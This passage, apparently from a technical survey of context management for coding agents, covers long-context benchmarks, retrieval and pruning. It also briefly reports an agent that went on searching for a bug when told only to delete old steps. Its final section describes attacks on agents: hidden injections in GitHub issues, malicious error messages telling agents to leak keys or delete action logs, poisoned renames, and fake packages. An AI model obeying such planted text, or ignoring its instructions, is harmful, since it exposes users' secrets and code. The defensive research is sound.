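| Find the functions that a given function calls | 65.4 | 74.6 |

GPT-4o could still look up a single function in a long input, but its score fell by more than half on the two tasks that required comparing or collecting functions from the whole input. Some of that drop comes from the tasks themselves, because a longer input has more functions to list. It also has more near-ties for the five "most similar" functions, which are the ones another model ranked closest.

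Questions about how functions depend on each other were often hard even in short inputs. In one task, the model read a description of a new function and had to find the existing functions that the new one would need to call. An agent has to do this whenever it adds a feature. GPT-4o scored 44.4 on the shortest inputs and 52.4 on the longest, so a shorter context wouldn't have solved the problem for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more sensitive to length. In another task, finding the functions that a given function calls, its score fell from 68.1 to 10.0.

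### Putting a repository into one prompt

*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) tested bug fixing with up to a million tokens of code. Each prompt contained the files that needed fixing, along with randomly chosen files from the same project. The models had no tools and had to write the patch in one go. In the May 2025 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 29% of the tasks at 32,000 tokens and 3% at 256,000.

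That comparison has two problems. Each length has its own 100 tasks, so the tasks at longer lengths may simply be harder. Also, Rando and colleagues list Claude's context window as 256,000 tokens, while Li and colleagues list it as 200,000. If the lower figure is right, many of the longest prompts wouldn't have fitted.

At 128,000 tokens, Claude had fallen to 15%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 22% of the same tasks, almost the same as its 23% at 32,000. Since the longer tasks weren't harder for Gemini, length probably did cause much of Claude's fall. Gemini's score changed little up to 256,000 tokens, then dropped to 7% at a million. GPT-4.1's scores were steady only because it failed nearly everything, never solving more than 2% of the tasks at any length.

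Context length had much less effect on multiple-choice questions about a repository. GPT-4.1 scored 72.6% at 32,000 tokens and 80.0% at a million, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 75.2% to 69.8% over the same range. Qwen2.5-14B, however, fell from 70.2% at 512,000 tokens to 40.0% at a million. A model can often choose the right answer using one passage, whereas a patch has to be correct in every detail.

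### Python, Java and COBOL

Maharaj and colleagues reused the Python questions from LongCodeBench and added questions about Java and COBOL. One set of COBOL questions is about the public code that calculates Medicare payments to hospitals, and the other is about an internal IBM system. Contexts ranged from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, and up to about a million for Java. The models answered each question once with four shuffled options and once without options. Another model judged the answers given without options.

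The Java results are the most useful for studying length, because the same 114 questions appear at every length. The scores below, from February 2026, are percentages of correct answers, first with options and then without. A dash means that the input exceeded the model's limit:

| Tokens | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 84.2 / 71.9 | 78.1 / 64.0 | 77.2 / 61.4 | 89.5 / 57.9 |
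| 64,000 | 85.1 / 70.2 | 81.6 / 57.9 | 73.7 / 62.3 | 85.1 / 59.5 |
| 128,000 | 86.0 / 70.2 | 79.0 / 73.7 | 74.6 / 55.3 | 65.8 / 59.6 |
| 256,000 | 87.7 / 78.1 | 79.0 / 61.4 | – | – |
| 512,000 | 82.5 / 71.1 | 78.1 / 55.3 | – | – |
| 1,024,000 | 80.7 / 69.3 | 78.1 / 53.5 | – | – |

With 114 questions, each score has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 9 points, so most of the changes in the Gemini and Claude columns could be noise. Llama's fall from 89.5% to 65.8% is too large to be noise. But its open answers to the same questions didn't get worse, so it could probably still follow the code. The long prompt may instead have made it worse at handling the multiple-choice format.

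The Java scores might understate the harm, because the questions are about four famous projects, including Kafka and Elasticsearch, and a model may remember some of the answers from training. Asking the same questions without any code would show how many it remembers.

On the IBM system, Gemini 2.5 Pro's multiple-choice score rose from 73.1% at 32,000 tokens to 93.7% at 512,000. This isn't good evidence that more context helped, because the questions differ between lengths and the percentages imply that there were only 26 questions at the shortest length. On the Medicare code, its score on open answers fell from 71.4% at 256,000 tokens to 32.0% at 512,000, while its multiple-choice score stayed at 94% or above. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar pattern. The drop could be due to the longer context or to harder questions.

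Open questions were harder than multiple-choice questions at every length. On the Python set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 38 points lower without options at 32,000 tokens and 33 points lower at 128,000. Length doesn't explain this gap, because it already exists in the shortest context. Four options give a 25% chance of guessing correctly and provide words to search for in the code. Length would be responsible only if the gap widened on the same questions as the context grew, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Java, from 14 points at 32,000 tokens to 25 at a million.

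The abstract also reports that shuffling the options lowered scores substantially. Of the three models tested on the Python questions in both studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-405B scored slightly higher with shuffled options than Rando and colleagues had found, while GPT-4o scored 2 to 4 points lower. Rando and colleagues had already placed the right answer at random, so there was little reason to expect a drop.

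### Newer models and newer kinds of attention

The code results above come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Newer models do much better on long inputs in general, but length still lowers their accuracy on some tasks. *LEAPS* (October 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. As inputs grew, the models became significantly worse at tracking a changing state and at learning patterns from examples. An agent has to track a changing state when it follows a variable through a program or a file through a series of edits.

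The GraphWalks benchmark tests looking up facts separately from combining them. It fills the context with a list of links between points and asks about the network they form. In Anthropic's June 2026 system card, as reported by Agentpedia, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 at a million tokens on finding the points that link directly to a given one. It scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million when it had to follow links outward step by step. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1 on the same step-by-step task. Tracing function calls through a repository is a similar problem, though real code also has names and folders as clues.

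Developers have tried to reduce the problems caused by long contexts by changing attention itself. In sparse attention, the model uses only a selected part of the context for each new token. In the earlier example, if it selected the relevant token and the 100 best-matching of the 100,000 competitors, the relevant token would again get about 60% of the attention, or somewhat less, depending on how well those competitors match. If the selection missed the relevant token, it would get none. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (December 2026) describes a sparse model with a window of 4 million tokens. At that length, the model scores 92.6% on RULER, a test that consists largely of finding planted facts, and starts answering after 45 seconds, compared with 10 seconds at a million tokens. Ordinary attention needs about 16 times as many comparisons for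 four times the input. Savant also scores 66.4% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, but that figure doesn't show how its coding performance changes with length.

Other methods change how the model represents position. One scales down the position numbers so that a long input fits into the range the model saw in training. Li and colleagues note that this takes only a little extra training. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context* divides the window into a near part and a far part and fills the far part with earlier text that shares tokens with the current text. On RULER, this method scored higher than ordinary attention with Llama-3.1-8B (70.8 against 69.9) but lower with Mistral-7B (67.8 against 75.5). These methods let a model accept longer inputs and often find facts in them. A separate test is needed to show whether they help it combine code from several files.

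### Effective context length

*Effective context length*, unlike the advertised window, is the largest context at which a model still meets a chosen standard of reliability on a particular kind of work, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. If $p(L)$ is the success rate with a context of $L$ tokens and $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable rate, then

$$L_{\text{eff}} = \max\{L : p(L') \ge \tau \text{ for every tested } L' \le L\}$$

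The same model can have a long effective context for finding a function and a short one for changing how three functions work together.

A team can measure the effect of context length using bugs from its own repository. It first gives the agent only the files and test results needed to fix each bug, then repeats the tasks with more and more of what an agent would normally accumulate, such as neighbouring files, old test output and earlier discussion. The model version, scaffold and tests must stay the same, and each context length needs several runs. The team should also save the exact prompts, because some scaffolds cut off long inputs without warning, which can look like a failure of the model.

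It helps to record whether the agent found the right code separately from whether its patch worked. If it found the code but the patch failed, better search won't help much. To narrow down the cause further, the task can be rerun with the same file moved elsewhere in the context, which tests the effect of position, or with unrelated filler replaced by similar code of the same length, which tests the effect of distractors.

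Testing an agent on a fixed prompt isn't enough, because its context grows as it works. An agent that starts well within its effective context length may exceed it after a few searches and a long test log. The test should therefore include full trajectories, although these add steps as well as tokens. Mittal (2026) argues in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that the steps harm performance more than the tokens do. The context limit also has to suit the least robust task the agent must handle, and the team should measure it again whenever the model or scaffold changes.

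Effective context length is sensitive to the chosen threshold. If a team required 70% correct open answers on the Java questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash would meet that standard at every length up to 512,000 tokens but miss it at a million, where it answered 79 of the 114 questions correctly. One more correct answer would have doubled its effective context length.

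## How should the agent choose what to read and what to drop?

Most agents find the right part of a large repository through text search, usually with the command `grep`, which lists every line containing a given string. In January 2026, all 14 agents that Zheng and colleagues surveyed had text search, while only five fully supported search by meaning. Text search is exact and always up to date, but the agent has to guess a word that appears in the code. A ranking formula called BM25 depends less on any single guess because it scores each file or passage by all the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight.

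Embedding search compares meanings instead of words. A model turns the query and each piece of code into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the search returns the pieces whose embeddings are closest to the query's. It can match "reject old vouchers" with a function named `check_coupon_expiry`, although they share no words. It also ranks tests, documentation and near-copies highly, because they are about the same subject.

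RepoCoder, a code-completion method from 2023, searches the repository more than once. The first query is the unfinished code. The model uses the results to write a draft, which becomes part of the next query. If the draft calls an invented function, `check_expiry(coupon)`, the second search may find the real one, `is_expired`. Agents now do much the same whenever they read a file, learn a name and search for it.

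The fourth method follows the structure of the program. A code graph has a node for each function, method or class, and an edge from each function to every function it calls.

### A lookalike and a caller

The following example extends one from Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *StateTape*. The task is to make `load_config` validate the configuration file and raise `ConfigError` when a key is missing. The agent has rewritten `load_config` and needs to know what else must change. The repository also contains these two functions:

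```python
def load_preferences(path):
    """Load and validate a user's configuration file."""
    return parse_and_check(path)

def start_server(path):
    settings = load_config(path)
    listen(settings.get("port", 8080))
```

A similarity search that uses the task as its query will probably rank `load_preferences` above `start_server`, because `load_preferences` shares the words "load", "validate", "configuration" and "file" with the task, while `start_server` shares only "load" and "config". But `load_preferences` never calls `load_config`, so it can stay as it is. `start_server` is one edge away from `load_config` in the call graph, and it has to change. It used to run on port 8080 if the file didn't specify a port, but with the new `load_config`, a file without a port stops the server from starting.

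A text search for `load_config` would have found this caller too. The graph is more useful when the function has a common name such as `load`, or when another file imports it under a different name. The graph can still miss calls, because some programs choose which function to call only while they run.

### Measuring what a search returns

Let $R$ be the code that a search returns and $N$ the code that the task needs. Precision is the share of the returned code that is needed, and recall is the share of the needed code that the search returned:

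$$\text{precision} = \frac{|R \cap N|}{|R|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|R \cap N|}{|N|}$$

Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Skip the Compressor*, tested how the choice of context affects the final patch. They gave GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 300 recent Python issues, and filled the same token budget for each issue in several ways. The model then wrote one patch, without tools. These are the results for GPT-5.6, with the share of lines from the files that needed editing as a rough measure of precision:

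| Contents of the context | Recall of files to edit | Lines from those files | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages ranked by BM25 | 58.3% | 20.9% | 29.0% |
| Passages ranked by embeddings | 57.9% | 16.5% | 22.7% |
| Whole files ranked by BM25 | 49.8% | 41.8% | 34.3% |
| Files named by the model, plus text search | 79.0% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| The files that the real fix changed | 97.0% | – | 49.3% |

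The best practical method in the table was also simple. It shows the model a list of file paths, asks twice which files must change, and keeps the files named in both answers. The model can then request up to four text searches for definitions or callers. SweRank, a retriever trained to rank functions for a given issue, did almost as well, with a resolve rate of 43.0%.

An issue in the data-versioning tool DVC shows how similarity search can retrieve the wrong files. The issue included a shell script that ran `dvc add` and `dvc diff`. Both passage searches filled the context with test files. BM25 on whole files returned `commands/diff.py`, but the fix belonged in `repo/diff.py`. An agent with tools could have searched again, so a poor first search probably harms a full agent less than these results suggest. Outsiders can also influence what a similarity search returns by planting decoys or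 hostile text.

Yu and colleagues measured precision and recall during full runs. Their benchmark, TraceBench, stops Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 403 points where it is about to edit a file, and compares its context with what the rest of the task requires. Only 27% of the tokens in the context were needed, and 58% of the needed tokens were missing. The missing code was mostly definitions and callers near the place to be edited. Adding the whole file that the agent was about to edit recovered 38% of the missing code, while StateTape, which follows the call graph, recovered 68% with fewer tokens.

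That comparison somewhat favours StateTape, because StateTape labels the code it retrieves by the same four rules that TraceBench uses to define needed code. The labels also come from a model that used the reference patch, so code needed for a different but correct solution counts as unneeded.

Retrieving notes from earlier tasks is also difficult. In *SWE Context Bench* (2026), letting agents choose freely among such notes brought limited gains and sometimes hurt performance.

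### Masking and summarising old output

An agent rereads everything in its context at every later step. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* that an average run on SWE-bench Verified ended with 48,400 tokens in the context after 40 steps. If the context grows evenly, the agent reads about half that many tokens at an average step, or about a million over the whole run. Tool output made up 63% of the final context.

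The simplest remedy is observation masking. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) replaced all tool output older than ten turns with a short note that text had been omitted, but kept the agent's reasoning and commands. If the agent needs an old file again, it has to reopen it. The right window depends on the scaffold. Ten turns suited SWE-agent, but OpenHands did badly until its window was raised to 58 turns.

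Masking slows the growth of the record but doesn't stop it, whereas summarising limits its length. In the version that Lindenbauer and colleagues tested, whenever 31 turns have accumulated, a model condenses the oldest 21 and the previous summary into a new summary. The last ten turns are kept in full.

Summarising can make runs longer. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, runs with summaries took 15% more turns than runs with no context management. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide the signs of failure that would otherwise make the agent stop. Zheng and colleagues also saw runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lengthen, from an average of 41.5 steps to 53.5. Using masking first and summarising only very long runs was 7% cheaper than masking alone and 11% cheaper than summarising alone, though the test covered only 50 tasks.

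### Pruning with a second model

Masking removes text by age, whether or not it still matters. SWE-Pruner, by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Pruner*, selects by relevance instead, before the text reaches the agent. When the agent opens a file, it can add a question, for example how the program checks expiry dates. A small model then gives each token a relevance score $s_t$ and keeps line $j$, with tokens $T_j$, if the average is above a threshold $\tau$:

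$$\frac{1}{|T_j|}\sum_{t \in T_j} s_t > \tau$$

The agent should drop whole lines rather than parts of lines, because an edit usually has to quote the existing code exactly. When Yang and colleagues deleted 20% of the tokens in every line of an otherwise good context, the resolve rate fell by 9.7 points, and many patches no longer matched the file. A compressor that cut mostly whole lines from the same files did no harm.

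Xiao and colleagues' AgentDiet removes text after the agent has had a chance to use it. It looks for useless text such as long lists of passed tests, repeated text, and expired text such as files opened during a search that has ended. After step $s$, a cheaper model reads steps $s-3$ to $s$ and shortens only step $s-2$, provided this saves more than 500 tokens. In one case it cut a step with a long test log from 1,995 tokens to 259.

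Xiao and colleagues first tried having the agent delete its own old steps, but Claude 4 Sonnet kept looking for the bug even when explicitly told only to delete steps.

Deleting text reduces cost by a smaller percentage than it reduces tokens, because providers charge less for input that hasn't changed since the previous call, and changing an old step cancels that discount for everything after it.

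### Keeping up with the agent's own edits

A model can't detect from the wording of old text whether the file has changed since. CORVUS, by Zheng and colleagues, avoids outdated copies by changing how the agent reads files. The read command only adds the file to a list and leaves a short marker in the record. Before each step, the scaffold loads every listed file from disk and puts the current contents at the end of the prompt, so the context never holds two copies of a file. In ordinary runs with Claude Sonnet 4, 26% of file reads were repeats. But the agent can't take a file off the list, so files it has finished with stay in the prompt.

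StateTape works with single functions and also covers test results. In the configuration example, the agent's old copy of `load_config` is inaccurate after the edit. If the old version used a helper `read_json` and the new one doesn't, the copy of `read_json` is still accurate but no longer useful.

After every edit, StateTape updates the code graph and logs two sets of functions. $X$ contains those that the edit changed or deleted, and $\partial X$ those whose own text is the same but which gained or lost a call. Suppose a record $r$ entered the context at step $\tau_r$ and shows the functions $\rho_r$. StateTape flags it if

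$$\rho_r \cap (X \cup \partial X) \neq \varnothing$$

where both sets cover all edits since $\tau_r$. A small model then replaces the flagged record with the current code, drops it and leaves a note, asks the agent to rerun the test, or keeps it. It also removes material the agent has finished with and fetches code up to two calls away from the change. Yu and colleagues prove that no outdated read, edit or test result escapes flagging as long as what a record shows depends only on the text and outgoing calls of its functions. A changed constant at the top of a file breaks that condition.

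*Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Ledger, an execution-state layer that keeps a similar log but also checks the agent's commands. Ledger uses fixed rules to record what the agent has read, edited and run, and adds a short status report to each prompt. If the agent tries to reread unchanged lines, Ledger points it to the earlier output instead of running the command. If the agent repeats a test without having edited anything, Ledger runs the test but adds a warning to the result.

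Targeting repetition makes sense because, according to earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite, 72% to 81% of failed runs had already identified the file that needed changing. With the model MiniMax M2.5, the status report alone raised the number of solved tasks from 379 to 385 out of 500, the command check alone raised it to 402, and the two together raised it to 405.

The developers of these methods, and Lindenbauer and colleagues for the first two, report the following results against the same agents without context management:

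| Method | Saving | Change in resolve rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 10–57% of cost | −4.0 to +2.8 |
| Summarising | 0–55% of cost | −9.0 to +3.2 |
| SWE-Pruner | 23–38% of tokens | +1.2 to +1.4 |
| AgentDiet | 40–60% of input tokens, 21–36% of cost | −1.0 to +2.0 |
| CORVUS | 9–50% of input tokens | −1.2 to +1.4 |
| StateTape | No net figure | +1.5 to +6.2 |
| Ledger | 16–53% of input tokens, 24–32% of cost | +3.4 to +8.0 |

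The studies used different models, scaffolds and benchmarks, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Changes of one or two points are also smaller than the gap that Bjarnason and colleagues found between the best and worst runs of one unchanged agent. StateTape's largest gains come from a benchmark with only 48 tasks, where one task is worth 2.1 points. Ledger's result with GPT-5 mini is harder to attribute to chance, since it solved 59 tasks that the plain agent failed and failed only 19 that the plain agent solved. But that comparison also used only one run of each agent.

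### Does learned compression beat masking?

Lindenbauer and colleagues argue that having a model summarise the record isn't worth the effort. Summarising never clearly beat masking in their five set-ups, and masking was cheaper in four. Both methods lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score in thinking mode, masking by 4 points and summarising by 9.

The SWE-Pruner paper argues the opposite. In its test, the agent solved 62% of tasks on its own, 64% with SWE-Pruner and 56% with summarising. However, the test had only 50 tasks and didn't include masking.

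*Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (Zou, Wang and Hao, 2026) compared masking and pruning on 499 tasks, using two small models. With Qwen3-4B, masking solved 12.2% of tasks and SWE-Pruner 13.4%, against 14.5% with the full record. With SWE-Master-4B, a version with further training on software tasks, masking solved only 17.6%, SWE-Pruner 24.0% and the full record 27.5%. Masking can therefore substantially reduce the number of tasks solved, but the study kept only the last three tool outputs, a much tighter limit than ten turns. SWE-Pruner also left more text in the context: with Qwen3-4B, it used 29,100 tokens per step, compared with 20,100 for masking.

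Their own method has a model compress old output into vectors instead of shorter text. With SWE-Master-4B, it solved 21.8%, which is better than masking but worse than SWE-Pruner. With Qwen3-4B, it did no better than masking. *On Problems of Implicit Context Compression for Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that another method of this kind worked on single-step tasks but did significantly worse than the baseline on SWE-bench Verified. One possible reason is that small errors in the compressed text build up over many steps.

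The choice of method seems to matter less with stronger models. Yu and colleagues compared the methods on three benchmarks, using six agents built on recent Claude and GPT models. Averaged over the 18 combinations, masking raised the resolve rate by 1.4 points, summarising by 1.0 and a pruning model in the style of AgentDiet by 1.7. (Their figures for CORVUS look odd, because five of the six agents have exactly the same resolve rate on SWE-bench Pro with and without it, which separate runs would rarely produce.) Savings don't always carry over either. When Zheng and colleagues ran AgentDiet with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it cut input tokens by only 5%, compared with 23% for masking.

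Masking is therefore a sensible default for a capable agent if the window suits the scaffold. StateTape gained 3.6 points on average in the same 18 combinations, probably because it has information that the other methods lack. When Yu and colleagues replaced StateTape's log of edits with a model's reading of the text, Claude Sonnet 5's score fell by 3.1 points.

Masking works surprisingly well. On TraceBench, keeping only the ten most recent records removed 87% of the needed tokens in the context, yet masking did not lower the resolve rate in any of the 18 combinations. Perhaps agents can easily reread what they need, or perhaps TraceBench classes too many tokens as needed.

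### Cutting the agent's own reasoning

Masking, SWE-Pruner and CORVUS all keep the agent's earlier reasoning, and cutting it would save little. In the runs that Xiao and colleagues measured, the agent's messages took up 13,700 of the 48,400 tokens, but 11,900 of those 13,700 were commands and the code inside them. The remaining 1,800, about 4% of the total, were explanation. This share may be larger for models that keep long reasoning in the context.

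Dropping the agent's reasoning can lose more than dropping file contents. The reasoning records why the agent rejected an explanation or chose one file over another, and the agent can't recover that by reopening a file. If the agent rules out the time zone as the cause of a coupon bug and then drops that note, it may investigate the time zone again.

Xiao and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of deleting an agent's reasoning, with a baseline that deleted every long step completely after a delay of two steps. The agent solved 58 of 100 tasks instead of 65 and took an average of 45 steps instead of 40. Lindenbauer and colleagues attribute the decline to the broken chain of reasoning. But the deleted steps also contained tool output, so the result doesn't show whether losing the reasoning or losing the output caused the decline. A proper test would delete only the reasoning and keep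 every command and output.

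## What can an attacker do through the files and text an agent reads?

An attacker can deliberately put misleading material into an agent's context. In the earlier sections, most such material got there by accident, or researchers added it to study its effect. A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of tokens, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. For example, an agent that opens an issue to label it may treat a command inside the issue as part of its task. Context poisoning is any change to code or text that makes an agent write worse code, even if the change contains no instruction.

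An attacker may want the agent to write wrong code, which fails at its task, or vulnerable code, which does its task but leaves a security hole. Or the attacker may want a harmful action while the agent is working, such as sending out a password. Much depends on what the attacker can change:

| What the attacker controls | Who can usually change it | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|
| Issues and comments | Anyone with an account | Harmful action or vulnerable code |
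| Source files | Contributors to the project | Wrong or vulnerable code |
| Documentation and standing instructions | Maintainers and contributors | Any of the three |
| Packages | Anyone who registers a name | Harmful action |
| Tool output | Whoever runs a service the agent calls | Harmful action |
| Benchmarks that agents learn from | Whoever publishes them | Vulnerable code |

The attacker's aim determines which defences can help. A sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks, can stop an agent from sending a password to a stranger. It doesn't stop the agent from delivering vulnerable code, because that code leaves the sandbox as part of a normal patch.

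### Hidden instructions on GitHub

GitHub hides HTML comments when it displays an issue, but an agent that receives the issue's raw text reads them. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI systems. They found 2,281 cases, of which only 43 were attacks, or about one per 3.3 million items searched.

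The attacks were rare but well aimed. More than half targeted agents that sort issues, review changes or run automated checks for a project, and these agents often have powerful access rights. One in five attacks named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker must have studied the project's set-up. One of these was in an issue in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's code agent. The issue looked like an ordinary bug report but contained hidden text meant to make an agent expose an access token.

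Two thirds of the 2,281 cases were messages that projects had left for their own agents, for example to record which agent had claimed a task. Anyone who can comment can imitate these messages. In ten projects, these messages recorded approvals or skipped checks.

When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. The result is reassuring only for attacks that people have hidden on GitHub so far. The search didn't cover visible text, where an attacker can disguise a suggestion as ordinary advice from a developer.

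### Patches that pass every test and are still unsafe

Agents sometimes write vulnerable code without any attacker. Peng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *When “Correct” Is Not Safe*, call a patch "functionally correct yet vulnerable" (FCV) if it passes all the tests but contains a security hole. Such patches can pass because tests mostly check that the code does its job and rarely check how an attacker could misuse it. With mini-SWE-agent and unaltered issues, 4.3% of Claude Sonnet 4's passing patches and 6.0% of Qwen3-Coder's were FCV. With two more elaborate scaffolds, the rates for the four models tested, including these two, ranged from 0% to 4.1%.

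These rates are rough because a language model classified the patches as vulnerable or not, and at rates this low a few false alarms make a big difference. The model also checked for only four kinds of weakness, so the patches may contain others.

Peng and colleagues then added a suggestion to each issue that was phrased as helpful advice but would introduce one of the four weaknesses. They tested 12 combinations of model and scaffold on tasks that each had already solved. Suggestions that would expose sensitive information, such as by logging it, led to a passing but vulnerable patch in 15.0% to 56.3% of tasks. Suggestions aimed at SQL injection, where a user's input can alter a database query, succeeded in at most 2.8%. More detailed logging is a common and innocent request, whereas models have learned to avoid the well-known causes of SQL injection.

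The agents followed the instructions in the issue, which a stranger may have written. A stranger is entitled to report a bug but not to decide how the project handles passwords, and the agent can't tell from the issue's text where that authority ends.

A monitor that watches the agent's actions could easily miss this attack, so someone has to inspect the patch itself. Peng and colleagues recorded normal runs, inserted the suggestion into the issue afterwards, kept the agent's original actions and had the model finish from there. Attacks aimed at exposing information still succeeded in 47.5% of tasks with Kimi K2, compared with 54.2% in ordinary attacked runs, and in 25.0% with Qwen3-Coder, compared with 19.0%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to contamination of the model's internal state, which they didn't examine directly. A simpler explanation is that the suggestion was still in the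 context when the model wrote the patch.

### Poisoning code without changing what it does

Source files can mislead a model without containing any instructions. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a malicious contributor makes a change that leaves the program's behaviour the same, such as renaming a variable. A colleague's coding assistant later includes the changed code in its prompt and writes worse code as a result. In the paper's demonstration, renaming one shared variable made GitHub Copilot suggest a database search that was open to SQL injection, where it had previously suggested a safe one. The effect appeared in repeated sessions and persisted when the variable was moved to another file. GitHub has since fixed this case.

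The attacker has to predict what the assistant will read. For the 2025 version of the paper, Štorek and colleagues intercepted the network traffic of seven assistants. All seven included code from the file being edited and took other code mainly from files open in the editor and the chat history. None let users see what it had gathered. An agent that runs its own searches is less predictable, but an attacker could plant terms that it is likely to search for.

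Most renames do no harm, so Štorek and colleagues searched automatically for the ones that do, trying many and favouring combinations that make the model less confident in its answer. Across eight models, the attack turned an average of 83.7% of correct solutions to short Python problems into wrong ones. On a set of security-related problems, in 52.3% of cases it made models write code that worked but had a security hole. GPT-4.1 was among the harder models to mislead on one set of problems, where the attack succeeded 40.7% of the time, but it succeeded 81.8% of the time on another set.

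By comparison, Mahmud and colleagues found a fall of at most 6.7 points with undirected rewrites. Much of the gap probably comes from XOXO's search for bad cases, but XOXO also used older models that answered once and couldn't run their code. An agent's tests might catch many of the ordinary bugs.

The search succeeds mainly by making many attempts. Trying renames without guidance worked almost as well, and guidance added at most 8.8 points. On average, finding a bug took between 20 and about 500 queries, depending on the model and the problems, while finding a security hole took thousands. With so many attempts, some of the failures may be due to chance.

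In the security failures that Štorek and colleagues examined, the code was missing a check, such as one on a user's input, but contained no suspicious line. This makes the flaw hard to spot for reviewers and for tools that look for known bad patterns.

Štorek and colleagues tried adversarial fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of an attack, but XOXO still succeeded more than 87% of the time on every model they retrained. They argue that XOXO exploits the general tendency of models to treat equivalent programs differently, rather than a single flaw that training could remove. There are practically unlimited ways to rename things in a program, so training on some of them leaves the others available, and the attacker can run the search again on the retrained model.

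### Packages that don't exist until an attacker registers them

Models sometimes recommend software packages that nobody has published. An attacker can register such a name and publish malicious code under it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected about 200,000 answers from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist at the time. In the 2024 study that Churilov repeated, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The one open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, was at 4.8%, within the range of the commercial models.

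The five models had 104 invented names in common, and an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several AI companies at once. Such registrations seem uncommon so far. About 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, and names on a list that Churilov had accidentally made public were registered no more often than the rest. Still, at least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed, and after the test someone registered another invented name and put malware there.

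The answers in this study came from models without tools. When an agent tries to install a package that doesn't exist, it gets an error and can look for the right one. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent has no obvious reason to suspect the package.

An attacker can also make the agent choose a particular package by adding text to a rule file, which holds a project's standing instructions for agents. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) reports a test of this attack on five packages, using OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The average success rate was 82.6% with the text at the start of the file, 74.0% in the middle and 77.3% at the end, though the differences between positions may be noise.

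### Attacks through error messages

An agent has to pay attention to error messages to debug code. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who exploits this by controlling a service that the victim's tests have to call, such as the back end of a web application. When a test fails, the service returns advice on fixing the problem that harms the victim if followed. The service's operator has good reason to report errors, but no right to decide what happens to the victim's files and passwords.

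Fu and colleagues tested attacks with ten harmful goals on a small to-do application written in four programming languages. With five models in mini-SWE-agent, the attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 runs, or 94.8%.

The same text was much less effective in a document or a log than in a response to the agent's own action. In a test of three of the goals, GPT-5.4-mini followed the advice in 8.9% of runs when it was in a document, 35.6% when it was in a log, and 93.3% when it was in a response. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%. The task told the agent to look at the text in every case, so the agent didn't simply miss it in the document. A test that plants hostile text only in documentation could therefore make an agent seem far safer than it is.

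Fu and colleagues also compared mini-SWE-agent with two commercial agents, keeping the model the same in each pair. Codex ran GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are the success rates for four of the ten goals and for all ten together:

| Goal of the attack | mini-SWE-agent, GPT | Codex | mini-SWE-agent, Claude | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the record of the agent's actions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
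| Install an untrusted package | 100% | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Send out a private key | 93.3% | 93.3% | 100% | 60.0% |
| Loosen file permissions | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| All ten goals | 84.7% | 61.3% | 98.0% | 58.7% |

The commercial agents were safer overall, but the average combines attacks they always resisted with attacks they never resisted. It also gives collecting an IP address the same weight as stealing a private key. The figure for each goal comes from only 15 runs, and the agents could carry out the harmful actions without asking anyone.

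Some of the resistance depended on wording. Fu and colleagues reworded three attacks that the commercial agents had mostly or completely resisted, replacing explicit commands with more general language about diagnosis and repair. The attack on file permissions then succeeded in 46.7% of runs with Codex and 40.0% with Claude Code. If an evaluation uses only one wording, people reading its results can mistake a reaction to suspicious words for an understanding of the danger.

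One of the ten attacks only wastes money. The service keeps returning requests for another attempt, and successful attacks with 100 retries used about 12 million tokens on average, compared with 6,000 for the normal task. A step limit would have capped the loss, but the minimal scaffold had none.

### Teaching an agent an insecure habit

Some experimental agents improve themselves by attempting benchmark tasks, studying the record of what went wrong, and rewriting their own tools or instructions before the next round. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether a poisoned benchmark could teach such an agent to write vulnerable code in later work.

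The benchmark tasks asked for programs that fetch web pages over a secure connection. Such a program normally checks the site's certificate to make sure it's connected to the real site. The test servers had certificates that fail this check, so the agent could pass the benchmark only by switching the check off. Developers sometimes do this on private test servers, so the benchmark doesn't look obviously malicious.

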